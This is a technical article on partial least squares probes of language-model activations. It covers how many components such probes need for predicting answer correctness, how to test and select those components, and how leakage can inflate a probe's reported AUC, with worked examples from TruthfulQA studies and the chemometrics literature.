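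For a single label, O-PLS starts by computing w1 and p1 as usual. It then takes the part of p1 perpendicular to w1, rescales it to length 1, and uses it as the weight vector of an orthogonal component. By the formula for w2 above, this vector is −w2. The component's score has zero covariance with the label because w2 is perpendicular to X'y. O-PLS subtracts the part of X that this score explains and repeats the procedure on the remainder. After removing K − 1 orthogonal components, it fits ordinary one-component PLS to the filtered table.

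In the two-feature example, the orthogonal component is x2. Removing it turns x1 into x1 − 0.8x2, which is the best linear rule, so one predictive component is enough where ordinary PLS needs two.

For a single response, O-PLS with one predictive and K − 1 orthogonal components makes exactly the same predictions as PLS with K components, because each orthogonal component removed reduces the number of ordinary components needed by one. *PLS post-processing by similarity transformation* (2005) describes the two methods' predictions as identical. Boulet and Sabatier (2020), in *Further investigations on the relationship between the OPLS preprocessing and the NAS*, reach the same conclusion from earlier work, which includes a proof by Verron and colleagues. Trygg and Wold claimed only "preserved prediction ability" in their abstract.

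Boulet and Sabatier also measured how much structure remains in the data after the filter is applied. They filtered four sets of spectra, including measurements of apricots and grapes, and then fitted three regressions. One used the normal PLS weights, another gave every variable the same weight, and the third used only one variable. After enough filtering, all three gave practically the same predictions, because the rows of the filtered table had become nearly parallel.

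O-PLS is popular because many users find its results easier to interpret, but Boulet and Sabatier are sceptical of that benefit. They warn that the filtered signal can contain features of other substances in the sample and can lose features of the substance of interest. The two-feature example has the same problem, because x2 gets its weight of −0.8 only for cancelling noise. A large entry in a correctness direction may also be there only because it cancels noise.

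### What the number of components counts

O-PLS shows that a K-component PLS regression for one label contains a single predictive direction. K is the number of dimensions PLS used to estimate that direction, not the number of separate features of correctness inside the model.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give a minimal example with two predictors, x1 and x2, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.5 between them. The outcome is x1 plus independent noise. The first PLS component weights the predictors by their covariances with the outcome, which are (1, 0.5) because x2 is correlated with x1. Its score is therefore proportional to x1 + 0.5x2, which has a correlation of about 0.94 with x1. PLS needs a second component to recover x1 exactly.

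The same pattern appeared in simulations with real word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. The simulated outcome was built from three directions in a 300-dimensional space. A linear outcome depends only on their weighted sum, which is itself a single direction, so there was one direction to find. With one component, the PLS coefficients had a cosine similarity of about 0.69 with a lightly regularised least-squares solution. With ten components, the similarity was at least 0.98. The extra components improved the estimate of that one direction, but the PLS subspace did not recover the three original directions. Its average cosine with them was only about 0.3, roughly what recovering one of the three would give.

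K can also be smaller than the number of features. Suppose a model represents the correctness of history answers along one axis and of arithmetic answers along another. If the two signals are equally strong, there are equally many questions of each kind, and the noise is the same in every direction, the difference of means points halfway between the two axes. X'X stretches both axes equally, so multiplying by it doesn't change this direction, and PLS finishes after one component despite there being two features.

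Cho and colleagues find that probes work best with 2 to 8 PLS dimensions. This number depends on how the difference of means lines up with other variation in the activations, and on how much data is available to estimate the correction, so we can't infer from it how many correctness features the models have. A nonlinear classifier could draw a more complicated boundary in the same coordinates, but PLS would still have chosen those coordinates using only X'y and X'X.

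### Why individual components have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to inspect each component and give it a name, such as "factual knowledge" or "hedging". The predictions provide no basis for this, because least-squares predictions don't depend on the choice of coordinates, as noted above. If T contains the K scores and β their regression coefficients, rotating the scores with an orthogonal matrix Q gives TQ, and refitting gives Q'β. The predictions are

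TQQ'β = Tβ,

exactly as before. The same is true for logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the type of probe that Cho and colleagues use. It is not true for a lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and therefore depends on the choice of axes.

Cho and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their method fixes the subspace only up to rotation, so individual components can't be interpreted. They also treat the similarity between their number of dimensions and the three confidence mechanisms reported in another study as a coincidence. The PLS algorithm does return one particular set of components, apart from their signs, but it chooses them by covariance, in a fixed order, and the resulting axes need not match variables the model uses.

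Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted a suppressor in simulated data and checked whether partial least squares recovered it. They fitted two components and applied varimax, a rotation that concentrates each axis on a few features to make it easier to describe. The second rotated axis was useful for prediction, and its scores correlated with the outcome at 0.19 to 0.35. But its cosine with the planted suppressor was only 0.04 to 0.29, close to what a random direction would give. A component can therefore help prediction without matching the variable that makes it useful.

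Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also fitted three components to predict people's emotional ratings of English, Polish and Spanish words. In all eight analyses, the leading rotated axis was the expected emotional one, and another axis separated technical words, such as "industrial" and "metal", from emotional ones, such as "blessings" and "compassion". They interpret this other axis as a correction for words that the leading axis weights badly, rather than as a second dimension of emotion. A later component in a correctness probe might similarly separate short answers from long ones.

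Statistical tests don't settle how to name the components either. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's tests can show that an unrotated component adds predictive signal beyond the components before it. After rotation, the evidence applies only to the subspace as a whole, so individual axes have no significance levels.

### Targets with several columns

The number of dimensions has a different meaning when the target has many columns. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) predicted human brain activity from language-model activations. One dataset contains recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The others cover people watching a film and people hearing stories in an fMRI scanner.

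The method, reduced-rank regression, first uses ridge regression to predict all the brain responses together. It then finds the k patterns across responses that account for the most variation in these predictions and keeps the activation directions that predict them. Finally, it projects the activations onto those k directions and fits a new ridge regression.

Tens of dimensions, about 1–3% of the original number, were enough for nearly the best performance on held-out data. The average for the podcast was 20, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Directions learned from one group of listeners also worked well for other listeners, but transferred less well between datasets.

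Here the rank measures how many different patterns of brain response the activations can usefully predict. Two electrodes can respond to different properties of a word and therefore need different directions. A single correctness label provides only one pattern to predict, so reduced-rank regression would always return a rank of one, no matter how many components PLS needed for the same data. A researcher looking for several correctness directions with this method would need several label columns, such as one for factual accuracy and another for valid reasoning.

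Even with many columns, PLS doesn't identify what each direction represents. Paris and Finn decoded the loudness of speech better from their subspace than from a PCA subspace of the same size, although the language models had received only a transcript. They attribute this to linguistic features that vary with loudness. They leave open whether the low rank reflects the language models or the limited detail of the brain recordings.

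## Choosing the number of components

PLS can extract hundreds of components from a typical activation dataset, so the researcher has to choose how many to keep. Squared error on the training labels is not enough alone to make this choice, because it never rises as the number of components, K, increases. The researcher also needs either held-out data or a penalty for complexity.

### What the selection rules optimise

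Cross-validation is the standard method for choosing the number of components, K. The researcher fits PLS with each candidate K on the training folds, scores it on the test fold, and keeps the K with the best average score. The choice can depend on the scoring metric.

For a probe that has to rank answers, the natural score is the AUC. Chemists more often use PRESS, the predicted residual sum of squares, which adds up the squared differences between held-out labels and their predictions. Q2 puts PRESS on a fixed scale:

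Q2 = 1 − PRESS / (sum of squared differences between the labels and their average).

Q2 is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average label every time, and negative for anything worse. On a given dataset, the K with the lowest PRESS also has the highest Q2.

AUC and PRESS can rank models differently. Suppose a test fold contains two correct and two incorrect answers. One model predicts 0.60 and 0.55 for the correct answers and 0.50 and 0.45 for the incorrect ones. It ranks both correct answers above both incorrect ones, so its AUC is 1, but its predictions are all far from 0 and 1, so its PRESS is 0.815. A second model predicts 0.90 and 0.45 for the correct answers and 0.50 and 0.10 for the incorrect ones. It ranks one of the four pairs wrongly, so its AUC is 0.75, but its PRESS is lower, at 0.573. PRESS also penalizes predictions of 1.5 and 0.5 for a correct answer equally,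 although 1.5 is better for ranking.

Whichever score is used, it is often nearly flat around the best K, so the exact position of the maximum may be due to chance. The one-standard-error rule therefore picks the smallest K whose average score is within one standard error of the best. It estimates this standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the best K's scores across folds by the square root of the number of folds.

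### Why a component costs more than one degree of freedom

Information criteria don't need held-out data. They add a penalty for complexity to the training error and choose the K with the lowest total. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in the form that Krämer and Sugiyama (2010) use in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, is

BIC = squared training error + log(n) × σ² × DoF,

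where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in the label, and DoF is the model's degrees of freedom.

The degrees of freedom measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the labels. When one example's label changes slightly, its own fitted value changes by some fraction of that amount. The degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions over all examples, averaged over the noise. A model that always predicts the average label has one degree of freedom, because each of the n labels contributes 1/n to its own prediction. Regression on K principal components has K + 1, because the labels affect only the K coefficients and the intercept, not the components.

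In PLS, a change in one label also turns the weight vectors. The fitted value therefore responds both through the coefficients and through the directions themselves, which usually makes the total larger than K + 1. For one component on standardised data, Krämer and Sugiyama derive the estimate

DoF = 3 + (s's / s'Ss) × [trace(S) − 2 s'S²s / s'Ss],

where S is the correlation matrix of the activation dimensions and s is the vector of their covariances with the label.

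The formula's value ranges from 2, when all d dimensions are perfectly correlated and there is only one direction to choose, to d + 1, when the dimensions are uncorrelated in the training data and S is the identity matrix. In the uncorrelated case, one component has as many degrees of freedom as ordinary least squares on every dimension, because the two methods give the same fit.

For cases in between, Krämer and Sugiyama prove a lower bound. If the first principal component explains at most half the total variance, one PLS component has at least

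1 + trace(S) / λmax

degrees of freedom, where λmax is the variance along the first principal component. If that component explains 10% of the variance, the bound is 11, while counting components would give 2. With 640 answers, each degree of freedom has to reduce the squared training error by log(640) ≈ 6.5 times the noise variance to pay for itself, so the difference matters.

A component usually, but not always, uses more than one degree of freedom. The bound does not apply when one factor dominates the data. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki computed the estimate on simulated data of this kind with random labels, and it was 1 or lower in 16–23% of samples.

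Krämer and Sugiyama compared PLS with principal components regression on an ozone dataset with 12 variables, repeatedly training on 50 examples and testing on 153. The two methods predicted about equally well. Cross-validation chose fewer components for PLS, but the PLS models had more degrees of freedom. Every PLS model had at least 4 degrees of freedom, and those with three or more components had over 10, close to the 13 of ordinary least squares. At equal degrees of freedom, the two methods had almost the same training error. If PLS needs five dimensions where PCA needs fifty, the difference is therefore partly due to each PLS dimension using more degrees of freedom.

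In their simulations, BIC with the estimated degrees of freedom predicted about as well as ten-fold cross-validation. BIC with the naive count tended to choose larger models, sometimes with a higher test error. The derivation assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance, which 0/1 correctness labels don't have, so cross-validation is the safer choice for probes.

### The design of the eleven-model study

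Cho and colleagues choose K by cross-validated AUC. They study GPT-2 (124, 355 and 774 million parameters), Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion), Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The GPT-2 models are base models, trained only to predict text, while the others were also trained to follow instructions.

The main results use last-token activations on TruthfulQA's paired answers, taken from the layer with the highest cross-validated AUC in each model. That layer is the final one in all three GPT-2 models and is 46–75% of the way through the larger models.

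They then run five-fold grouped cross-validation for each K of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16 and 32, training a logistic regression on the K scores in each round. The regression uses C = 0.1 in scikit-learn, which makes its penalty on squared weights ten times as strong as the default.

### The sweep from 1 to 32 components

In every model, AUC rises, peaks between 2 and 8 components, and then falls. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the one-standard-error rule to the published figures, first in its usual form and then with a correction explained below.

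| Model | AUC, K = 1 | AUC, K = 2 | Best AUC (K) | AUC, K = 32 | K by one-standard-error rule | K with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.790 (3) | 0.676 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 (3) | 0.673 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.895 (4) | 0.813 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 | 4 | 3 |
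| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.919 (5) | 0.881 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 | 2 | 2 |

The best K improves on one component by 0.024 (Qwen2.5-14B) to 0.068 (Qwen2-7B). Because the activations are standardised, the first component is the difference of means in standardised coordinates, and the gains over it come from the later components. Adding the second component gives more than half of the gain in every model.

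Using too many components lowers AUC more than using too few. GPT-2's AUC falls by 0.137 between K = 3 and K = 32, which is 18% of its peak. Nine of the eleven models do worse with 32 components than with one. The exceptions are Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-14B's AUC falls only 0.012 from its peak.

### Applying the one-standard-error rule

Cho and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the AUC across the five folds. For Qwen2-7B it is 0.011 at the best K, so the standard error is 0.011/√5 ≈ 0.005. The rule therefore accepts any K with an AUC of at least 0.891. Two components give an AUC of 0.882 and three give 0.892, so the rule selects three rather than five.

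Across the eleven models, the rule picks two components for three models, three for seven, and four for one. This narrows the reported range from 2–8 to 2–4. Two of the choices are very close. GPT-2 misses the threshold for two components by about 0.001, and Qwen2-1.5B misses the threshold for three by about the same amount.

Dividing by √5 treats the folds as independent, but any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training sets replaces 1/√5 with √(1/5 + n2/n1), where n2 and n1 are the sizes of the test and training sets. With five folds, n2/n1 is 1/4 and the standard error becomes 1.5 times as large. The rule then picks two components for seven models and three for the other four. The correction was designed for repeated random splits, so it is only approximate here.

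The uncertainty may also be smaller, because a hard fold lowers the AUC for every K, so the difference in AUC between two values of K probably varies less across folds than either AUC does. The published deviations are for each K separately, so they don't show how much less. Even so, no version of the rule used here picks only one component for any model, and the second component looks worthwhile for all of them.

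### Other datasets and layers

Cho and colleagues repeated the sweep for Qwen2-7B at layer 20 on four datasets, including SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims to verify), and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). This sweep includes K = 12 but not K = 4.

| Dataset | AUC, K = 1 | Best AUC (K) | AUC, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.929 (12) | 0.892 |
| SciQ | 0.963 | 0.967 (3) | 0.942 |
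| FEVER | 0.948 | 0.963 (5) | 0.948 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.902 | 0.914 (2) | 0.851 |

Components after the first add 0.087 to the AUC on TruthfulQA, but only 0.004 on SciQ, 0.012 on CommonsenseQA and 0.015 on FEVER. The FEVER result uses only 300 examples, and its AUC falls from 0.948 to 0.935 at two components before rising again, so a gain of 0.015 may not mean much. On three of the four datasets, the difference of means on standardised activations performs almost as well as the best PLS result.

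In the second sweep, the AUC on TruthfulQA peaks at 12 components, outside the range of 2 to 8. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two sweeps agree because the AUC at K = 8 is 0.924, within one standard deviation of the peak. But the main sweep, which used the same model, dataset and layer, peaks at 5, and its AUC falls by 0.020 from the peak to K = 16, compared with only 0.002 in the second sweep. Details of the protocol can evidently move the peak by several components. In another check, cross-validation inside the training folds chose 5 to 8 components for GPT-2-Large, which peaks at 3 in the main sweep.

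The choice of layer affects AUC more than the number of components, K. Cho and colleagues ran the full grid of layers and values of K for one model. With K fixed at 5, AUC rose from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. With the layer fixed at 23, it rose from 0.86 with one component to 0.92 with five. They describe layer selection as 11 times more important, which is the ratio of the percentage improvements (77% and 7%). In AUC points, the ratio is about 7 (0.40 against 0.06). Both ratios depend on including layer 0, which nobody would choose for a probe. The practical advice to tune the layer first and then K still seems right.

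The best K also varied by layer, from 3–4 in early layers to 4–8 in late ones. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a higher signal-to-noise ratio in late layers. If so, the best K depends on how precisely the data can determine each component, as well as on how the model represents correctness.

### What the decline after the peak means

Cho and colleagues treat the decline in AUC as their main evidence that the correctness signal is low-dimensional. They argue that adding dimensions would be "neutral at worst" if correctness were spread across many directions. Since AUC falls, they conclude that the extra directions carry variance unrelated to correctness.

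When labels are limited, adding components can make PLS worse at classifying new answers, even if the signal is spread evenly across many dimensions. Suppose there are 768 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class means differ by 0.072 in every dimension. With 640 labeled answers, half of them correct, one PLS component has an expected AUC of about 0.83 on new answers. With all 639 components, PLS fits the training labels exactly, but the expected AUC drops to about 0.65. The drop comes entirely from estimation error, because the later components fit chance correlations among the dimensions.

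As with the history and arithmetic features above, one component can combine all 768 weak signals. We therefore can't infer from an early peak whether the signal is carried by a few dimensions of the model or all of them.

The curve may instead fall because later components overfit. PLS uses the labels again to fit each new component, and the part of the labels left to explain contains more and more noise. Some of the study's results fit this explanation. The standard deviation across folds for GPT-2 grows from 0.003 at K = 1 to 0.034 at K = 32, and Cho and colleagues attribute the decline above 16 dimensions to "overfitting to training noise". Small label budgets also limited performance. With eight components on Qwen2-7B, the AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.865 with 100 labels to 0.894 with 400.

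Under both interpretations, later components add more noise than signal at this sample size. The interpretations differ on whether those components contain signal that more labels would recover. If the components do contain such signal, the peak depends on the dataset as well as the model.

Repeating the sweep with more labels could distinguish between the two explanations for the decline in AUC. Under both, the decline should shrink as the sample grows. If only a few components are useful, the curve should level off at the same K. If estimation error hides useful components, the peak should move to larger K and the best AUC should keep rising. TruthfulQA's 817 questions are too few for this test, but TriviaQA could supply tens of thousands of labelled answers.

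A researcher could also test this with simulated labels, by keeping the real activations, picking a single direction, and generating labels from each answer's position along it plus enough noise to match the real probe's AUC. The resulting data has exactly one signal direction and realistic correlations among the dimensions. If the sweep still peaks at 2 to 8 components and then declines, a single direction would produce curves like the observed ones.

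Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran a similar simulation with word vectors. They generated an outcome from one direction in 300-dimensional data with 4,000 examples, and the signal explained 70% of the outcome's variance. The one-standard-error rule usually picked two components when the features were independent and six when they were real word vectors, which are correlated. Smaller models predicted worse on the word vectors, so six was a reasonable choice for prediction, even though only one direction carried signal. The simulation had only five runs per setting, and word vectors are not residual-stream activations, but the result shows that a best K between 2 and 8 is compatible with a single direction.

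The sweep supports the conclusion that a PLS probe trained on several hundred TruthfulQA answers works best with a handful of components. Cho and colleagues base their claim about causal dimensions on interventions, not on this sweep.

### Testing whether the components predict anything

A selection rule always returns some number of components, K, even if the activations contain no information about the label. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki developed tests of whether PLS predicts better than chance and whether each further component adds anything.

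The basic test uses many random splits of the data into halves, 50 in most of their experiments. For each split, it fits one PLS component on one half, predicts the outcome in the other half, and computes the correlation r between predictions and outcomes. It then transforms each correlation to z = arctanh(r), which makes its distribution closer to normal. With J splits, the test statistic is

t = (average z) / [S × √(1/J + n2/n1)],

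where S is the standard deviation of the z values. The test compares t with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

The term n2/n1 is again the Nadeau–Bengio correction. An ordinary t-test would use only 1/J, as if 50 splits of one dataset were 50 independent experiments. With equal halves, the correction makes t about seven times smaller. At a nominal 5% error rate, the uncorrected test falsely detected a signal in 27–40% of simulations with no signal.

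The corrected test is an approximation, and Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend it only for samples of at least 25 with a stable rank of at least 3. Stable rank is trace(S)/λmax, which also appears in the lower bound on degrees of freedom. A stable rank of at least 3 means that the first principal component explains no more than a third of the variance. They checked this rule in 25 settings with no real signal. It flagged every setting where the false positive rate was too high at the 5% or 10% level, but missed some where the test was too cautious. They advise against using the approximation at the 1% level.

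The test fails at low stable rank because the splits stop providing different information. If nearly all the variance lies along one axis, every training half gives the same direction, up to its sign. The 50 correlations then all depend on one number, the full-sample correlation between that axis and the outcome. The resulting t values don't follow the expected distribution, and no rescaling fixes this.

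For such data there is an exact permutation test. It keeps the splits fixed, shuffles the outcomes, and recomputes the average z, including the PLS fit on each half. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an average z at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

This is valid at any sample size, provided the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. An older permutation test recomputes the cross-validated Q2 after each shuffle. On word-vector data, the older test took 115–125 times as long as the corrected t-test, and the new permutation test took 7.5–15 times as long. The corrected t-test also needed a median of about 22% fewer examples than the older test for the same chance of detecting a signal.

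### Testing later components in order

To test the second component, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki deflate the data by the first and run the same test on what remains. They test later components the same way, in the order PLS extracts them, and stop at the first result that isn't significant.

Testing several components normally raises the risk of at least one false positive, but the stopping rule prevents this. Suppose the third component is the first without real signal. A false positive can then occur only if the third test is significant, because otherwise testing stops there. If the third test is valid at the 5% level, the chance of that is at most 5%, however many components follow.

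Deflation makes it hard to keep each test valid. If the earlier components are fitted to the full dataset, the "held-out" half has already influenced them. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki therefore prove their guarantee only for a simpler procedure, which uses one split chosen in advance, fits all components on the training half, and tests each on the other half. The standard version assumes normally distributed data, but a permutation version needs only independent examples. For the repeated-split test, they rely on simulations with at most three rounds of deflation, in which testing continued past the planted signals no more often than the nominal error rate allows. Shuffling the outcomes after full-data deflation doesn't give an exact test either.

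A significant result means that the component's score is positively correlated with what the earlier components left unexplained, so some positive weight on the score would reduce the expected squared error. This doesn't guarantee that the weight PLS fitted is a good one or that the AUC will be higher.

### Significance and selection can disagree

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki illustrate the difference by using PLS to predict pleasantness ratings of 13,365 English words from word vectors. The model explains 0.601 of the held-out variance with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. They describe this curve as flat after two components, so a selector that favours small models stops there. The corrected t-test nevertheless gives p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ for the third component and 10⁻¹¹ for the fourth.

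A single run of the single-split procedure on these data gave correlations of 0.741, 0.341, 0.205, 0.108 and 0.057 between each component's score and the remaining held-out error. All five components were significant. The fifth explains only about 0.3% of the variance left over by the first four, but it is significant because the test half contains 6,683 words. With 320 held-out examples, about half of a typical correctness dataset, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.15.

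A significance test measures the evidence that a component has any predictive value, so with enough data it will detect very small contributions. A selection rule keeps a component only if its contribution outweighs the error added by estimating it. Neither gives the number of signal directions, because PLS can need several components to estimate a single direction, and all of them can be significant.

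Choosing the highest AUC can also keep a component that a significance test might well reject. For example, in the main sweep for Qwen2-7B, it keeps the fifth component, which improves AUC over four components by 0.002, less than half of one standard error.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not try their tests on probes of language-model activations. The tests would need to be modified for TruthfulQA pairs, because the two answers to a question share its text and so aren't independent examples. Random splits would often put one answer in each half, and shuffling all the labels would give some questions two correct answers and others none. A suitable permutation test would keep both answers in the same half and randomly swap the labels within each pair.

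## How a supervised projection can make a probe look better than it is

PLS uses the correctness labels to choose its directions, so the answers in its training data look better separated than new answers will. This can inflate a probe's reported AUC if the researcher includes test rows when fitting the projection, puts answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, chooses the number of components or the layer using the same folds that supply the reported score, or presents the fit to the training data as evidence.

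### How much separation PLS finds in noise

Suppose the activations contain no information about correctness. The activations of n answers are all drawn from the same distribution, with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and a random half of the answers are labeled 1. The first weight vector points along the difference of the class means, g = m1 − m0.

Every answer helps to determine g. An answer x with the label 1 adds 2x/n to it, and an answer with the label 0 adds −2x/n. The score x·g therefore contains the term 2‖x‖²/n for a "correct" answer and −2‖x‖²/n for an "incorrect" one. The average of ‖x‖² is trace(S), so these terms push the two class averages apart by

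gap = 4 trace(S) / n.

The other answers add random variation to each score. The covariance matrix of g is 4S/n, which makes the variance of the scores within a class about 4 trace(S²)/n. For normally distributed scores the AUC is Φ(gap / (√2 × sd)), as in the worked example with two features. Substituting the gap and the standard deviation gives

apparent AUC ≈ Φ(√(2D/n)), where D = (trace S)² / trace(S²).

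D is the effective dimension of the activations. It equals m when m independent directions share the variance equally, and is smaller when a few directions dominate. The true AUC is 0.5 in every case.

| Effective dimension D | Answers n | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,600 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.638 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.921 |

The apparent AUC on noise depends only on the ratio of D to n. Lowering it to 0.55 would take about 127 answers per effective dimension, or 12,700 answers for D = 100.

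Standardising the activations can greatly raise the effective dimension, D. In the earlier example with one very large dimension among 768, D is only 1.7 before standardising, so with 640 answers and no signal the apparent AUC would be about 0.53. Standardising raises D to 768 and the apparent AUC to 0.94. Standardising was still the right choice in that example, but it makes the AUC on training data much less trustworthy.

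The formula requires the covariance matrix, and other measures of dimension can't replace D. For example, Cho and colleagues use distances between neighbouring activations to estimate an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 at the best layers. But a curved surface with ten intrinsic dimensions can extend into hundreds of directions, and PLS can fit noise in all of them.

Using more components inflates the apparent AUC further. If n equals D and the dimensions are independent with equal variance, a similar calculation gives an apparent AUC of about Φ(√(2K)) for K components, which is 0.921 for one component, 0.977 for two, 0.993 for three and 0.999 for five.

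Scoring a probe on the answers used to fit it can inflate its AUC even when the signal is real. In the earlier example of a weak signal spread evenly over 768 dimensions, one PLS component has an AUC of about 0.83 on new answers, but about 0.98 on the answers used to fit it.

### Cross-validating only the probe

A researcher might fit PLS on all the answers, compute the scores, and then run five-fold cross-validation on a logistic regression that uses those scores. Each fold holds out its test answers from the logistic regression but not from PLS, which was fitted to those answers and their labels. Each test answer's score therefore includes its own term of 2‖x‖²/n or −2‖x‖²/n, with the sign set by its label.

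With a single component, the logistic regression determines only which end of the scale means "correct" and where to put the cut-off. The test AUC is therefore nearly the same as the apparent AUC. On noise with D = 100 and n = 100, the researcher would report a cross-validated AUC of about 0.92. More folds or a stronger penalty on the classifier would not change this, because the error occurs before the classifier is fitted.

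Fitting PLS separately on each training part solves the problem. A test answer then doesn't contribute to g, so its score no longer includes its own term, and the average AUC on noise returns to 0.5.

Geneticists have made a similar error when selecting genes for a classifier. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) examined claims that a handful of genes could classify tumour samples with almost no errors. The original studies had either tested the classifier on samples used to select the genes or started cross-validation only after the selection. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside every fold on two published datasets, the error for a small set of genes was no longer zero.

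Kuligowski, Pérez-Guaita and colleagues gave a similar warning about PLS classifiers in metabolomics, the study of small molecules in biological samples, in *Evaluation of the effect of chance correlations on variable selection* (2013). Cross-validating a classifier after selecting variables can give overly optimistic results. PLS weights every variable instead of dropping most of them, but it also uses the labels.

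Standardising is less risky than PLS because it doesn't use labels. Computing the means and standard deviations from all the answers usually changes the AUC very little, but there is still no reason to do it, since both can be computed from the training part alone.

### Why score plots mislead

Papers often illustrate PLS with a plot of the first two or three scores, coloured by class. If the plot shows the same answers used to fit PLS, we should expect two separate clusters even with random labels.

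In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) tested PLS-DA on uniformly distributed random points with random labels. They reduced the ratio of samples to features from 2:1 to 1:2, 1:20 and 1:200 and plotted the PLS scores each time. The two groups moved further apart at every step until they were cleanly separated.

The formula above predicts this. The features were independent, so D is the number of features, and the predicted apparent AUC for one component is about 0.84 at a ratio of 2:1, 0.98 at 1:2, and almost exactly 1 at 1:20 and 1:200. The cross-validated error rates for the first component were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, so all four classifiers did about as well as guessing.

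Cho and colleagues plot their activations on three PLS components. The classes look more clearly separated for the three GPT-2 models than for the larger instruction-tuned models, although the GPT-2 models have a lower AUC (0.80–0.84 against 0.92–0.97). Cho and colleagues point out this mismatch but don't say whether they fitted PLS on the plotted answers. If they did, some of the visible gap is fitted noise. The plots also outline each class with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, and a few extreme answers can change this outline considerably.

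A fairer plot would show only held-out answers, with PLS fitted on the rest. A single split is best for this because separate folds produce slightly different components, sometimes with opposite signs, and plotting them on the same axes would blur any real separation.

### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Grouped cross-validation keeps near-copies of the test rows out of the training part, and the noise calculation shows how much is at stake.

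To test whether their probe depends on wording, Cho and colleagues wrote each TruthfulQA answer in five ways, for example by adding "The answer is:" or "Simply put," in front. The 817 questions had two answers each, so there were 8,170 rows but only 1,634 different answers.

Suppose the five versions of an answer had nearly identical activations, and each answer had a random label that all its versions shared. A random five-fold split would leave about three of the other four versions of a test row in the training part. Training on these copies would push the test row's score towards its label almost as strongly as training on the row itself. With D = 768, the cross-validated AUC would be about 0.78, even though the labels are random and PLS is fitted without the test rows.

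If all the rows from one question stay together, the AUC is 0.5. Cho and colleagues did group these rows by question.

### Choosing the number of components on the reported folds

Even if a researcher fits PLS only on training rows, they can still use the test labels to choose settings. If they try several values of K and report the highest cross-validated AUC, that score will tend to be too high, because the best K may have done well on those folds partly by chance.

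Rodríguez-Pérez, Fernández and Marco (2018) measured this effect in isolation in *Overoptimism in cross-validation when using partial least squares-discriminant analysis for omics data*. They generated normally distributed data with random labels, so the true accuracy was 50%. They fitted PLS using only the training data in each fold, picked the number of components with the best average accuracy across the folds, and recorded that accuracy as the result. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each combination of sample size (14 to 118), number of features (2 to 100) and type of cross-validation.

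With 50 samples and four folds, the average reported accuracy reached 67% for independent features and 70% for features with correlations of 0.9. With 18 samples, the reported accuracy in single runs sometimes exceeded 90%.

The bias grew with the number of features until there was one fewer feature than training samples, and then declined. The number of components that looked best peaked at the same point. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues explain that features beyond this point can't make the models more complex, because the sample size already limits the number of components. The added features only add noise, which favours simpler models.

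Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one sample at a time, had the largest overall error, and its average bias could exceed 20 percentage points with very small samples. The bootstrap, which trains on samples drawn with replacement and tests on those left over, had an average bias of at most about 3 points with 50 samples. On real gene-expression data from breast cancer patients, the models selected by leave-one-out also performed worst on fresh samples, so a poor selection method can harm the model as well as the estimate.

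Correctness datasets are larger, and researchers usually compare fewer values of K, so the bias should be much smaller. With 1,280 answers, half of them correct, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The best of eight independent useless probes would have an average AUC of about 0.52, and the best of 48, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B, about 0.54. Real probes at neighbouring layers or values of K give similar results, so choosing the best one inflates the AUC less. The AUC also varies less from sample to sample when it is near 0.9. In a study of this size, the AUC could plausibly be inflated by 0.01 or 0.02. That is as large as many of the differences researchers use to compare methods, though too small to make a useless probe look good.

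### In-sample fit as evidence

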